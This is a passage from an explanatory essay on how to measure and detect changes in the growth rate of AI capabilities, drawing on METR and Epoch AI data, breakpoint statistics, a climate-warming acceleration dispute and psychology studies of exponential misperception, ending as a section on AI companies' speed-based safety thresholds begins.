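A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would probably fit the early years badly. He expected the exponential and a slightly superexponential curve to fit the whole period best. The analyst then added the older models, but the curves still fit about equally well.

The reply was sensible, since a longer window normally separates shapes that look alike in a short one. It did not work here because the older data contain a visible kink, after which the horizon grows faster, and none of the four smooth curves fits it well. Extra history helps identify a curve only if the same curve applies throughout. The analyst thought two straight lines joined at a breakpoint would fit the full record better than a single line, but he did not try them.

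### The shape depends on the unit

The shape of the AI progress curve depends on the unit used to measure it, so even perfect data would not yield a single shape. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. An output counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to over 70%.

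The researchers summarised this progress in one equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + d × release date − b × log₁₀(task length)

Here p is the chance of success, d measures how fast models improve, and b measures how much harder longer tasks are. The researchers calculated from this equation that the length of task models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which they place at the fast end of existing estimates. They also calculated that the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

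The two figures describe the same improvement. In these data b is only 0.27, so success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and a slightly better model reaches the old success rate on much longer tasks. When Mertens and colleagues applied the equation to METR's data, b was 1.08, four times as steep. With that steepness and the same yearly improvement d, the doubling time would be about 11 months instead of 2.7. If b were close to zero, even a tiny improvement would produce a very short doubling time. For this reason, the researchers prefer to measure progress by success rates.

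In the fit, task length grows exponentially, the success rate follows a logistic curve towards 100%, and the logarithm on the left of the equation rises in a straight line. Whether AI is improving exponentially therefore depends on the unit, and no unit is correct for every purpose. An employer deciding whether to automate a particular task cares about how often AI fails at it, while someone worried about AI systems carrying out long projects alone cares more about task length.

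The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises people who draw exponential curves through benchmark scores. One such curve, for a benchmark that compares AI output with professionals' work, had a doubling time of 237 days and stood at 87% in early March. It would have passed 100%, the highest possible score, within seven weeks. The objection is correct, but the essay also treats the flattening of such scores as evidence that AI progress is slowing. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's score on a single benchmark flattens even when capability rises steadily. For a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, if capability rose 10 points a year from 135, the score would go from 10% to 48%, 88% and then 98%. The last step is small because few questions remain that the model can't already answer.

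### How long an unexplained trend should last

A trend's age might give some guidance about when it will end, even if the data cannot. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who expect AI progress to level off rarely explain why it should happen now. It cites forecasters who repeatedly predicted that solar deployment would level off while it kept growing, and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed the fall in birth rates slowing. When nothing better is known, the essay recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

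The reasoning assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's total life. For a trend that is a years old, this gives

chance of lasting more than s further years = a / (a + s)

If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend was seven years old in 2026. The formula gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. The distribution is too wide to predict much beyond that. Its middle half runs from 2.3 to 21 more years, and its 95% range runs from two months to 273 years.

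The answer also depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. The faster growth that METR measures from the start of 2024 was about two and a half years old in mid-2026, so the same formula gives it a 44% chance of ending within two years. Both trends come from the same chart. The choice of start date can distort the estimated growth rate, and it distorts the predicted lifetime too. The formula also does not predict whether a trend will end by slowing down or by speeding up.

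The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask about the future of a trend when it has become remarkable or seems to be faltering. Sandberg and colleagues accept that a rule of this kind can be used to estimate the date of a turning point if the start of the process is known, but they urge caution and cite published criticism of the rule. They reject the idea that the current level is likely to be about half the ceiling, because a logistic curve is near its bottom or top most of the time.

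The essay's examples are also a selection of failures. It mentions one trend that leveled off, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. A fair test would collect many growing trends, including those that stopped, and check how often they kept growing past a given age.

The argument still works against anyone who expects a plateau soon merely because every exponential must end. We can't work out when growth will end from that fact alone, or by fitting a logistic curve to early data. The essay treats forecasts based on causes, such as how fast companies can build data centres, as more reliable, and offers Lindy's Law only to people who distrust all such forecasts.

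## How long it takes to detect a change in the growth rate

The simplest description of the kink in METR's full record is two straight lines on a log scale, one for each growth rate. An analyst can test whether the second line is needed, but in the example series, a doubling of the growth rate takes about 8 months to detect even if the analyst knows when it happened, and longer if they have to estimate the date from the same data.

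### Fitting two slopes

A fit with one breakpoint adds a single term to the straight line:

log₂ y(t) = a + g × t + d × u(t)

Here u(t) is zero until the breakpoint, then equals the time since it. The growth rate is g doublings a year before the breakpoint and g + d after it, so d is the change in the rate. Least squares estimates a, g and d together, just as it estimates the height and slope of a single line.

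An analyst who doesn't know the breakpoint repeats the fit for each possible date and keeps the date that gives the smallest sum of squared distances. Suppose noiseless readings taken every six months are 8, 16, 32, 128 and 512. Their logarithms to base 2 are 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. A single line gives a sum of 0.7. A breakpoint at 6 or 18 months lowers it to 0.3, and a breakpoint at 12 months lowers it to zero. The fit with the 12-month breakpoint has a growth rate of 2 doublings a year before the breakpoint and 4 after.

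Adding a second slope lowers the sum of squared residuals at least slightly even when growth is steady, because the extra slope fits some of the noise. A closer fit is therefore not evidence of a change by itself. The analyst has to divide the estimated change, d, by its standard error. If the analyst fixed the date of the possible change in advance and the errors are independent, a steady series gives a ratio beyond about 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time.

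### The wait after a known breakpoint

Suppose the example series speeds up from 2 doublings a year to 4 on a known date, and the analyst already knows the old rate. Testing at the 5% level, the analyst reports a change when the new estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from the old rate. The power of the test is the chance of detecting a real change. For a power of 80%, the two rates have to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors apart, because a fifth of estimates fall more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value.

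The two growth rates differ by 2 doublings per year, so detecting the change requires a standard error of at most 0.71. A line fitted to one year of new readings has a standard error of 0.70, so detection takes about 12 months. By then the series has grown 16-fold instead of the expected fourfold.

The wait drops to about 8 months if the new line has to start where the old one ended. Its slope is then the only unknown, and the variance of that slope is s² / Σ tᵢ², where tᵢ is the time from the breakpoint to each reading. With readings after 2, 4 and 6 months, the standard error is 0.94 and the power is 57%. A fourth reading, after 8 months, lowers the standard error to 0.64 and raises the power to 88%.

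Smaller changes take longer to detect:

| New growth rate (doublings a year) | Wait with a separate new line | Wait if the new line joins the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 20 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 | 32 months | 20 months |

For a separate line and a change of D doublings a year, the earlier formula for the variance gives an approximate rule:

wait in years = (94 × s² / (r × D²))^(1/3)

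Halving the change in growth rate makes the wait to detect it about 1.6 times as long. Halving the noise shortens the wait by more than a third, while doubling the number of readings per year shortens it by only a fifth.

Joining the lines shortens the wait, but the fit cannot distinguish a jump from a faster trend. If the example series gained one extra doubling on the day of the supposed breakpoint and then kept growing at 2 doublings a year, after 8 months the joined line would show 4 doublings a year. A separate line would still show 2 on average. Several readings of the AI record involve such a jump, so an analyst who joins the lines should have a reason to rule it out.

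Both waiting times also assume that the analyst knows the old rate. Having four years of earlier data is nearly as good as knowing it exactly. If the old rate comes from a single year of readings, the power to detect a change after 12 months of new readings falls from about 80% to about 50%.

Persistent errors delay detection far more. If the noise were a pure random walk with steps of the same size, detecting a change from 2 to 4 doublings a year would take about four years, and detecting a change from 2 to 3 would take sixteen.

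### When the breakpoint is unknown

The analyst usually doesn't know the date of a change in advance and picks the date at which the bend looks strongest. The ordinary threshold of 1.96 then no longer applies. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, explains that a steady series, one whose growth rate never changed, has no true breakpoint for the estimate to approach, so the standard theory of testing doesn't apply. The remedy is to calculate the ratio at every admissible date, take the largest, and compare it with the largest ratios that steady series produce.

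Andrews (2003), in a correction published under the same title, gives the thresholds for long series. For a change in one parameter at the 5% level, the threshold is about 1.96 standard errors if the analyst tests only the midpoint of the series. It rises to 2.38 if the analyst searches the middle tenth, 2.95 for the middle 70%, and 3.12 for the middle 90%. An analyst who searched the middle 70% but kept the threshold of 1.96 would find a change in about a third of steady series.

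These values are not exactly right for a change of trend. Hansen (2012) points out in *Structural Breaks* that the theorem behind them assumes the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. In a trend the explanatory variable is the date, which only increases. Analysts of trends therefore simulate thousands of steady series with the same length and noise as their data, and take the threshold from the results.

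With a threshold of 3, the waits in the example series rise from about 8 months to 10 for joined lines, and from 12 months to 15 for separate ones. The extra two or three months seem worth accepting to avoid so many false alarms. Independent evidence about when the growth rate changed can remove part of the extra wait, because a search over fewer dates needs a lower threshold.

Testing repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, much as searching over dates does. Suppose the analyst knows the date of the possible change, fits trend lines that meet at that date, and runs a new test at the 5% level after each of the next six readings, which cover a year. Even if growth is steady, the chance of at least one false alarm during that year is about 20%.

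A long record may also contain several breakpoints. Bai and Perron (1995), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, search for the combination of break dates that leaves the smallest sum of squared residuals, and test a given number of breaks against one more. The search can fit noise because it tries many combinations, and even 24 readings can be divided into three consecutive groups in 253 ways. Each group also needs enough readings to estimate its own slope, which is a severe limit for AI series.

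### The dispute over a surge in warming

After the argument over the supposed pause, climate scientists asked whether warming had instead sped up since the 1970s. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) looked for breakpoints in four global temperature records that run to 2023. It found a change around 1970 in every record and none later.

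In their test on the HadCRUT record since 1970, the largest ratio came from a breakpoint in 2012, with warming of 0.19°C per decade before it and 0.29°C after. That is an increase of 53%, but the difference was only 1.53 standard errors, and it would have had to exceed 2.01 even if the date had been named in advance. For an unknown date, the researchers simulated 100,000 records with steady warming and found a threshold of 3.11. To count as a surge by that threshold, warming after 2012 would have had to reach 0.39°C per decade, more than double the earlier rate.

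Beaulieu and colleagues calculated how large a surge in warming would have to be to be detectable. They did not conclude that warming was steady. For a surge that began in 2010, the minimum detectable increase in the warming rate was 84% with data to 2024, and it falls to 58% with data to 2030 and 39% with data to 2040. For a surge that began in 2015, the minimum was 133% with data to 2024. Recent changes are the hardest to detect because so few readings follow them.

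When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the errors were independent, the test found extra breakpoints in 2000 and 2012. They regard these as spurious because the remaining errors were strongly correlated. They tested for a change in either direction. Testing only for faster warming would have lowered the threshold, but they rejected this because the idea that warming had sped up came from the same data.

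In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), Foster and Rahmstorf reached the opposite conclusion with essentially the same breakpoint test. On the raw temperatures, even with 2024 added, their test also fell short of 95% confidence. They then estimated how much of each month's temperature came from El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun's output, and subtracted it. In the adjusted data, the test found a breakpoint in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five of their temperature records.

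The two results are compatible because Foster and Rahmstorf detected the change by removing noise instead of waiting for more data. Removing noise accounts for most of the difference, since the 2024 study's ratio of 1.53 was only about half the threshold of 3.11. Foster nevertheless told Carbon Brief that the 2024 study had found a close call, according to Tandon (2026) in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*.

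The main weakness of the new result is that the adjustment is an estimate. The climate scientist Nathan Lenssen points out in *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026) that some natural variability remains in the adjusted series and that the tests do not allow for this uncertainty. The stated confidence is therefore too high, though nobody has calculated by how much. The agreement of the five records is weaker support than it seems, because they all measure the same planet's weather and share any flaw in the adjustment. When Foster and Rahmstorf left out the exceptionally hot years 2023 and 2024, only two of the five records still reached 95% confidence.

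Detecting a change is also easier than measuring the new rate. Foster and Rahmstorf fitted both a smooth curve and two joined lines, and could reject steady warming with either. But the two fits gave incompatible estimates of current warming, 0.25 to 0.29°C per decade for the curve and 0.34 to 0.42°C for the joined lines, depending on the temperature record. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the joined lines, which agree better with trends over moving ten-year periods, but the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told Carbon Brief that he doubted the rate was as high as 0.35°C. Beaulieu welcomed the study but warned that the acceleration might be temporary. Her co-author Robert Lund was less convinced that warming had accelerated at all, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

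Other measurements help more than another test on the same temperatures. According to an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre, satellite and ocean measurements already show a steady increase in the rate at which the Earth gains heat, with less year-to-year noise than surface temperatures. Acceleration also has a plausible cause, because countries have cut the sulphur pollution that used to reflect sunlight and mask part of the warming. Together with the adjusted record, this evidence makes some acceleration likely, although its size remains uncertain.

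A global average can hide a change that has already begun in some places. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (Bugajski, Pedersen and Vera-Valdés, 2026) estimated the acceleration separately for each part of the globe. With data from 1970 to 1990, 13.6% of the areas had at least a 90% probability of accelerating warming, and with data to 2026, 39.7% did. Some high-latitude regions gave the clearest early signals, but averaging them with areas where the change was weak delayed detection.

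### Fast detection and false alarms in AI data

An AI developer or a government may not want to wait a year for a reliable answer. It can act sooner on weaker evidence, but will then react to more changes that never happened. The example series shows how the trade works if the analyst knows the date, joins the lines, and reports an acceleration whenever the new rate appears to be above 3 doublings a year:

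| Time since the breakpoint | False positive rate if growth is still 2 | Chance of detection if growth is now 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 39% | 61% |
| 4 months | 26% | 74% |
| 6 months | 14% | 86% |
| 8 months | 6% | 94% |

After two months, this rule is only slightly better than tossing a coin. A higher cut-off would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real accelerations. Reducing both kinds of error requires more data or less noise.

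Ho and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on simulated AI progress. In the simulations, the capability of new models rises at a constant rate until a chosen date, then at a faster constant rate. Each model takes a random quarter of the available benchmarks, and the researchers reconstruct its capability from the scores, as they do with real models. They then fit two slopes and the breakpoint between them to the frontier models, and report an acceleration if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set ratio.

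Under moderate noise, this procedure detected a doubling of the growth rate within 2 to 3 months if all models accelerated. The simulated conditions were favorable. The simulation's example settings had 60 models a year and a typical error in a model's capability equal to about one month of progress, whereas the example series has six readings a year and errors equal to three and a half months of growth.

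Noise had the largest effect on detection time. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of 4 that the formula for the example series predicts. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had little effect, although the formula predicts that a fourfold acceleration would take about half as long to detect as a twofold one. Ho and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

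The procedure was fast but raised many false alarms. In simulations of steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. False alarms are likely because the rule uses the most favourable breakpoint and then considers only the ratio of the slopes, without accounting for the uncertainty in that ratio. The simulated errors were also independent, so persistent errors in real data could produce even more false alarms.

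Because the procedure raises so many false alarms, a reported acceleration is only weak evidence of a real one. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an acceleration is under way. Even if the procedure never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise that chance to just 23%, given a false positive rate of 38%. A positive result from a test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate would raise it to 64%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using their procedure to prompt further investigation, and suggest that methods designed for repeated testing could make it more reliable.

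On real data from 2023 onwards, the procedure put the breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95. Under the paper's conversion to time horizons, the rate rose from 1.9 to 3.7 doublings a year, almost the same as in the example series. Adding sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

The ratio of 1.95 is just below the preset threshold of 2, so the procedure did not formally detect an acceleration. Falling just short is only weak evidence against one, because estimates scatter around the true value and a real doubling of the growth rate would often produce a ratio below 2. But the false alarms in the simulations show that steady growth can also produce a ratio this high by chance. The result suggests an acceleration in 2024 but does not establish one.

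The estimated date, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it fits only loosely with the usual explanation that reasoning models caused the change. But breakpoints are hard to date precisely. In the example series, the estimated date has a standard error of almost three months, even with two years of readings on each side of the change. The five-month gap is therefore compatible with reasoning models as the cause, but also with several other explanations.

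### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI examined the same question in April 2026 by checking which curves would have best forecast later models. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because an extra slope improves forecasts only if the change is real and lasts.

The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a line with at most one breakpoint, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and five curves that bend upwards. The most extreme reaches infinity at a finite date.

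Epoch AI started the backtest of METR's horizons with the models released up to January 2024 and repeated the forecasts after adding each later model. The main score was the typical error for models released in the next six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance.

On three of the four measures, the forecasts gave strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to a single line from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across those three. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep.

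This is better evidence than a bend in a chart, because the lines separate models by how developers built them rather than at a breakpoint fitted to the data. The result also held for four ways of choosing the data, including one that interpolates between record-setting models so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress. But Epoch AI already knew that progress had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models when it chose the curves, so the division was not a prediction.

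The study leaves the new growth rate uncertain because several of the upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well as the separate lines but imply very different future growth. To see which curves were close to the best, Epoch AI removed single models or blocks of data and checked whether the ranking changed. It describes this technique as approximate, not a formal test, so the comparison has no known false positive rate.

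A jump also raises the fitted growth rate. In the example series, a one-off gain of one doubling halfway through a two-year window raises it by about 0.7 doublings a year. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as faster growth, METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024 is shorter than the doubling time of the continuing growth.

Epoch AI also warns that the category "reasoning model" combines more than one change. Over the same few months, developers gave models more computing power to work out their answers and made greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The data cannot separate the effects of these changes, so we cannot tell which of them would have to continue for the faster growth to last.

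The three measures that sped up are not independent of each other. They concentrate on programming and mathematics, and the ECI includes several of the benchmarks that make up the mathematics index. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML V2 could be a real exception to the acceleration. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, and such a short record of the old rate makes a change much harder to detect.

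The evidence for faster growth since 2024 in programming and mathematics is fairly strong, mainly because the trend lines with faster growth also predicted the performance of later models. The evidence is much weaker for AI capabilities in general. No method has yet separated the lasting increase in the growth rate from the one-off jump with much precision.

### Two models above the trend in cyber capabilities

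A more recent case shows how little can be learned from the first few measurements after a possible change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system, at a success rate of 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time, 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, the second for models since late 2024. The estimated growth rate rose from 1.5 to about 2.6 doublings a year.

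AISI recalculated the newer doubling time leaving out one model at a time, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on a single unusual model. This range is not a confidence interval, because the calculations share nearly all their models and tasks, and an error common to them would affect every result. METR's data on software tasks are stronger evidence for the figure, because they give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 at the same success rate.

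Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, scored well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. That caution was justified, because a line through two readings of the example series taken two months apart would have a standard error of 5 doublings a year. Two high readings therefore give almost no information about the new slope.

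AISI's test also has only six tasks that take an expert 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, so the results give little more than lower bounds on what the two models can do.

AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the tests comparable. The limit probably makes growth look slower than it is, because newer models gain the most from additional tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

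AISI's separate simulations of attacks on small company networks also support a rise in capabilities. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These results do not show whether capabilities jumped or began growing faster, either. If AISI's readings were as noisy and as frequent as those in the example series, AISI would need about ten more months of new models to detect a doubling of the February growth rate while allowing for a jump. It would also need longer tasks to measure those models.

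## How people misjudge exponential growth

AISI would not infer a new trend from two strong models, but many people judge where AI is heading by looking at a chart or remembering the last few releases, without fitting a line. Psychologists have tested intuitive judgements of growth since the 1970s and found that people usually underestimate exponential growth by a wide margin. With AI, people also make the opposite error and treat a single release as evidence of explosive growth.

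### Extending a series by eye

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the first few values of an exponential series and asked them to estimate a later one. A typical series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, growing about 2.7-fold a year, and would reach about 22,000 five years later. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

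Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the answers in a simple formula. If a quantity really multiplies by e^b every year, people answer as if it multiplied by

perceived yearly factor = α × e^(β × b)

A correct answer needs α = 1 and β = 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, someone extending the series above would multiply by 1.22 a year instead of 2.7 and arrive at about 400. Even a straight-line extension would be more accurate, because adding the last increase of 93 five more times gives 613. In the example series, the same misperception would make the doubling time seem to be 30 months instead of 6.

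Psychologists disagreed about why people underestimate exponential growth. Jones proposed that people fit a simple polynomial, such as a parabola, to the values they see. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, replied that the underestimation was well documented but the mental process behind it was not. He had adopted the view that people recognise the growth as exponential but misjudge its rate.

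A 1978 experiment is evidence against the idea that people extrapolate by fitting polynomials. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven values, with 20 seconds per problem. Someone fitting polynomials should predict higher numbers when given more values, but the students predicted lower ones. For a series that should have reached about 8,100, the curves fitted to their answers give roughly 780 with three values, 440 with five and 320 with seven. The researchers had expected this because they suspected that people look at the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink as more values fill the same range. They had already seen the effect in experiments without numbers, including one on duckweed spreading over a pond that was published only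 in 1979.

Seeing more values made the students' intuitive forecasts worse, although more values slightly improve a statistical estimate. Students who saw only three values were no more sensitive to the growth rate (the fitted β was close to zero in all groups), but they were more willing to name a large number. Frequent small upgrades to AI models might lead people to underestimate growth in the same way, but this is a guess based on an experiment with number series.

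People judge falling series much better than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar divided 35 students into two groups and had one group predict later values of falling series. One series fell from 22,026 to 403 in four years, and the correct prediction five years later was 3. The group's median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and its best quarter answered about correctly. Most of the decline in a falling series has already happened, and the answer has to lie between the last value and zero. If this carries over to AI, people should find it easier to predict the falling price of a fixed level of performance than the rising capability of the best model.

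Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and criticizes researchers for citing it for decades without checking it. Later experiments with different questions also found underestimation, so the general finding does not depend on that study. A harder objection to answer is that low predictions may be sensible outside the laboratory, where most exponential growth eventually slows. Students in the 1978 study were told to assume uninhibited growth, but people may not be able to set aside what they know about the world.

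### Doubling times and small steps

How people receive a growth rate affects how badly they extend it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how an epidemic of 974 cases would develop over 30 days. One group learned the daily growth in per cent and the other learned the doubling time. The table gives the share of participants who were biased, followed by the median answer:

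| Question | Growth in % a day | Doubling time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 65%; 5,000 | 41%; 15,000 | about 13,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 90%; 15,000 | 67%; 256,000 | about 1 million |
| Cases avoided by slowing from the faster rate to the slower | 94%; 8,600 | 87%; 82,000 | about 985,000 |

Participants did better on every question when given doubling times, even though doubling times are a poor unit for comparing two trends. They did worst on the last question, about how much difference a change in the growth rate makes. Even with doubling times, the typical answer was too low by a factor of 12. People who wonder whether AI progress has sped up face a similar question.

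*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, participants guessed the case count for each of the past five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

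In the second study, some participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady daily increases, and that cases were doubling every three days. This partly corrected their guesses. In the third, everyone learned the current count and the doubling time, then predicted the count 15 days ahead. Participants who made the prediction in three-day steps gave estimates 173% higher than those who predicted it directly. In both studies, the corrected group also supported social distancing more strongly.

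These results seem to contradict the older experiments, in which estimating year by year produced the same errors as estimating the whole period at once. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more receptive because the virus threatened them personally. A simpler possible reason is that each three-day step matched the doubling time, so participants only had to double the previous number, whereas Wagenaar's students had to work out the growth rate themselves. If so, the steps help people apply a known growth rate but not find it, and in AI the rate is the uncertain part.

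According to earlier work that Lammers and colleagues review, the bias persists when people are paid for accuracy and among those with more mathematical training. The people who know least about exponential growth tend to be especially confident. Someone who expects a $1,000 debt at 20% annual interest to grow by $200 a year would predict a balance of $3,000 after ten years, but the actual balance would be about $6,200. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with a stronger bias borrow more and save less.

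### Log scales and noisy data

A log scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people can extend accurately, so it ought to remove most of the bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants predicted the course of an epidemic from 20 charts each. They underestimated growth most on ordinary scales and late in the epidemic, while their predictions from log scales were close to the correct values. The researchers discarded answers above 50,000, five times the largest correct value. Discarding only high answers makes underestimation look worse, but this rule removed only about 1% of the answers.

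Log scales cause other mistakes. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people who saw an ordinary scale correctly answered about 90% of the questions that asked them to describe the data, but around 40% of them went wrong when comparing curves and predicting their growth. The log scale helped with that prediction but made the data harder to describe, because people read the small marks between the powers of ten as if they were evenly spaced. On another question, participants underestimated growth on the ordinary scale and overestimated it on the log scale. A log chart of AI progress therefore suits a reader who wants to extend the trend, if the actual values are printed beside the points.

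Most of these experiments used series in which every value lies exactly on a known curve. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) instead asked 521 people to extend scatterplots with different amounts of noise. People extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones, and they did better when there was less noise or the scale was logarithmic. The researchers still generated the data from a known curve. Forecasters of AI progress don't know the curve, so one who predicts values below the exponential may be biased or may have a good reason to expect a slowdown, and these experiments can't show which.

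### Claims of a plateau

Extending an exponential as a straight line can make AI progress look slower than it is. METR's best measured time horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November. A straight line adds another 260 minutes over the next nine months and reaches 580, while an exponential at the same rate reaches about 1,700.

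The other mistake is to treat a pause between two record-setting models, or one disappointing release, as the end of growth. This has little to do with the misperception that psychologists studied, because the person isn't extrapolating a growth rate. Noise makes the mistake easy. In the example series, a reading has a 34% chance of being lower than the one two months before it, even though the true value has risen by a quarter. The chance is still 11% for readings six months apart, and it drops below 1% only when they are a year apart.

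Measured AI capabilities kept rising after November 2024, when some commentators concluded that AI had hit a wall. News reports that month had said that OpenAI and its rivals were gaining less than they had hoped from training ever larger models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon on METR's January suite rose from 60 minutes to about 212, or 1.8 doublings in less than six months. On the ECI, GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, which is about four doublings of the horizon at roughly 5 points per doubling.

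The original reports may still have been right about larger models. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, and Epoch AI's later analysis found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The commentators were wrong to infer from slower gains with one method that overall progress was slowing, because other methods can speed it up.

GPT-5 prompted the next round of such claims. Many users had expected a leap and found a modest improvement. They were right if they compared it with o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. On METR's older suite, GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, less than one doubling above o3's. But the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had scored 5.4 minutes on that suite. GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long, which means a doubling about every six months, slightly faster than METR's long-run trend. Three and a half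 months after GPT-5, in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same suite, more than double GPT-5's horizon.

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, responded to talk of a plateau in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). He compared it to the first weeks of COVID-19, when many commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility even as cases grew exponentially. Extending METR's trend, he predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In early 2026, METR's standard estimate of the task length Claude Opus 4.6 could handle was about 12 hours, though only about 7 without the public tasks. His forecast held up reasonably well, if task length is a fair proxy for how long a model can work independently.

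The comparison with COVID-19 is less convincing. In early 2020, epidemiologists knew how the virus spread and why cases would keep multiplying until people changed their behaviour or became immune. No equally well-understood mechanism keeps AI capabilities doubling. Someone who doubted in 2025 that the trend would last may have understood exponential growth, but a single modest release was poor evidence for the doubt.

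### An explosion read from one release

In 2026, some people had the opposite reaction to Claude Mythos Preview and took it as a sign that progress had become explosive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, replied in May that the model was close to the ECI trend.

One release well above the trend is weak evidence of an explosion, because steady growth produces such readings too. In the example series, any given reading has a 4% chance of being at least twice its true value. Over two years and twelve readings, the chance of at least one that high is about 41%. People talk about that reading and forget the other eleven. METR's tasks were also too short to show how far above the trend Mythos Preview was.

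Marcus's reply answers the claim of an explosion well, but it gives little reason to think that progress is slow. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ECI had been rising nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before, so a model on the recent trend continues that faster growth. A general index can also hide a larger gain in one field. AISI's tests put Mythos Preview well above the trend in cybersecurity, which can be true even if the model is on trend in the general index.

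METR and dprkay both later found faster growth in Anthropic's index, which gave some support to those who had seen a change. But the steeper slope depends on models released after Mythos Preview, so nobody could have inferred it from that release alone.

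## AI safety rules that depend on the measured rate of progress

Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions if AI doubles the pace of AI development, which gives the company a formal reason to check whether its progress has sped up. The leading AI companies publish similar policies, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards for each. Most thresholds concern what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For AI that takes over AI research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set a threshold on the speed of progress, because faster progress could bring every other danger sooner and leave less time to prepare.

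### Three thresholds on speed

| Company and version | Speed | Compared with | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
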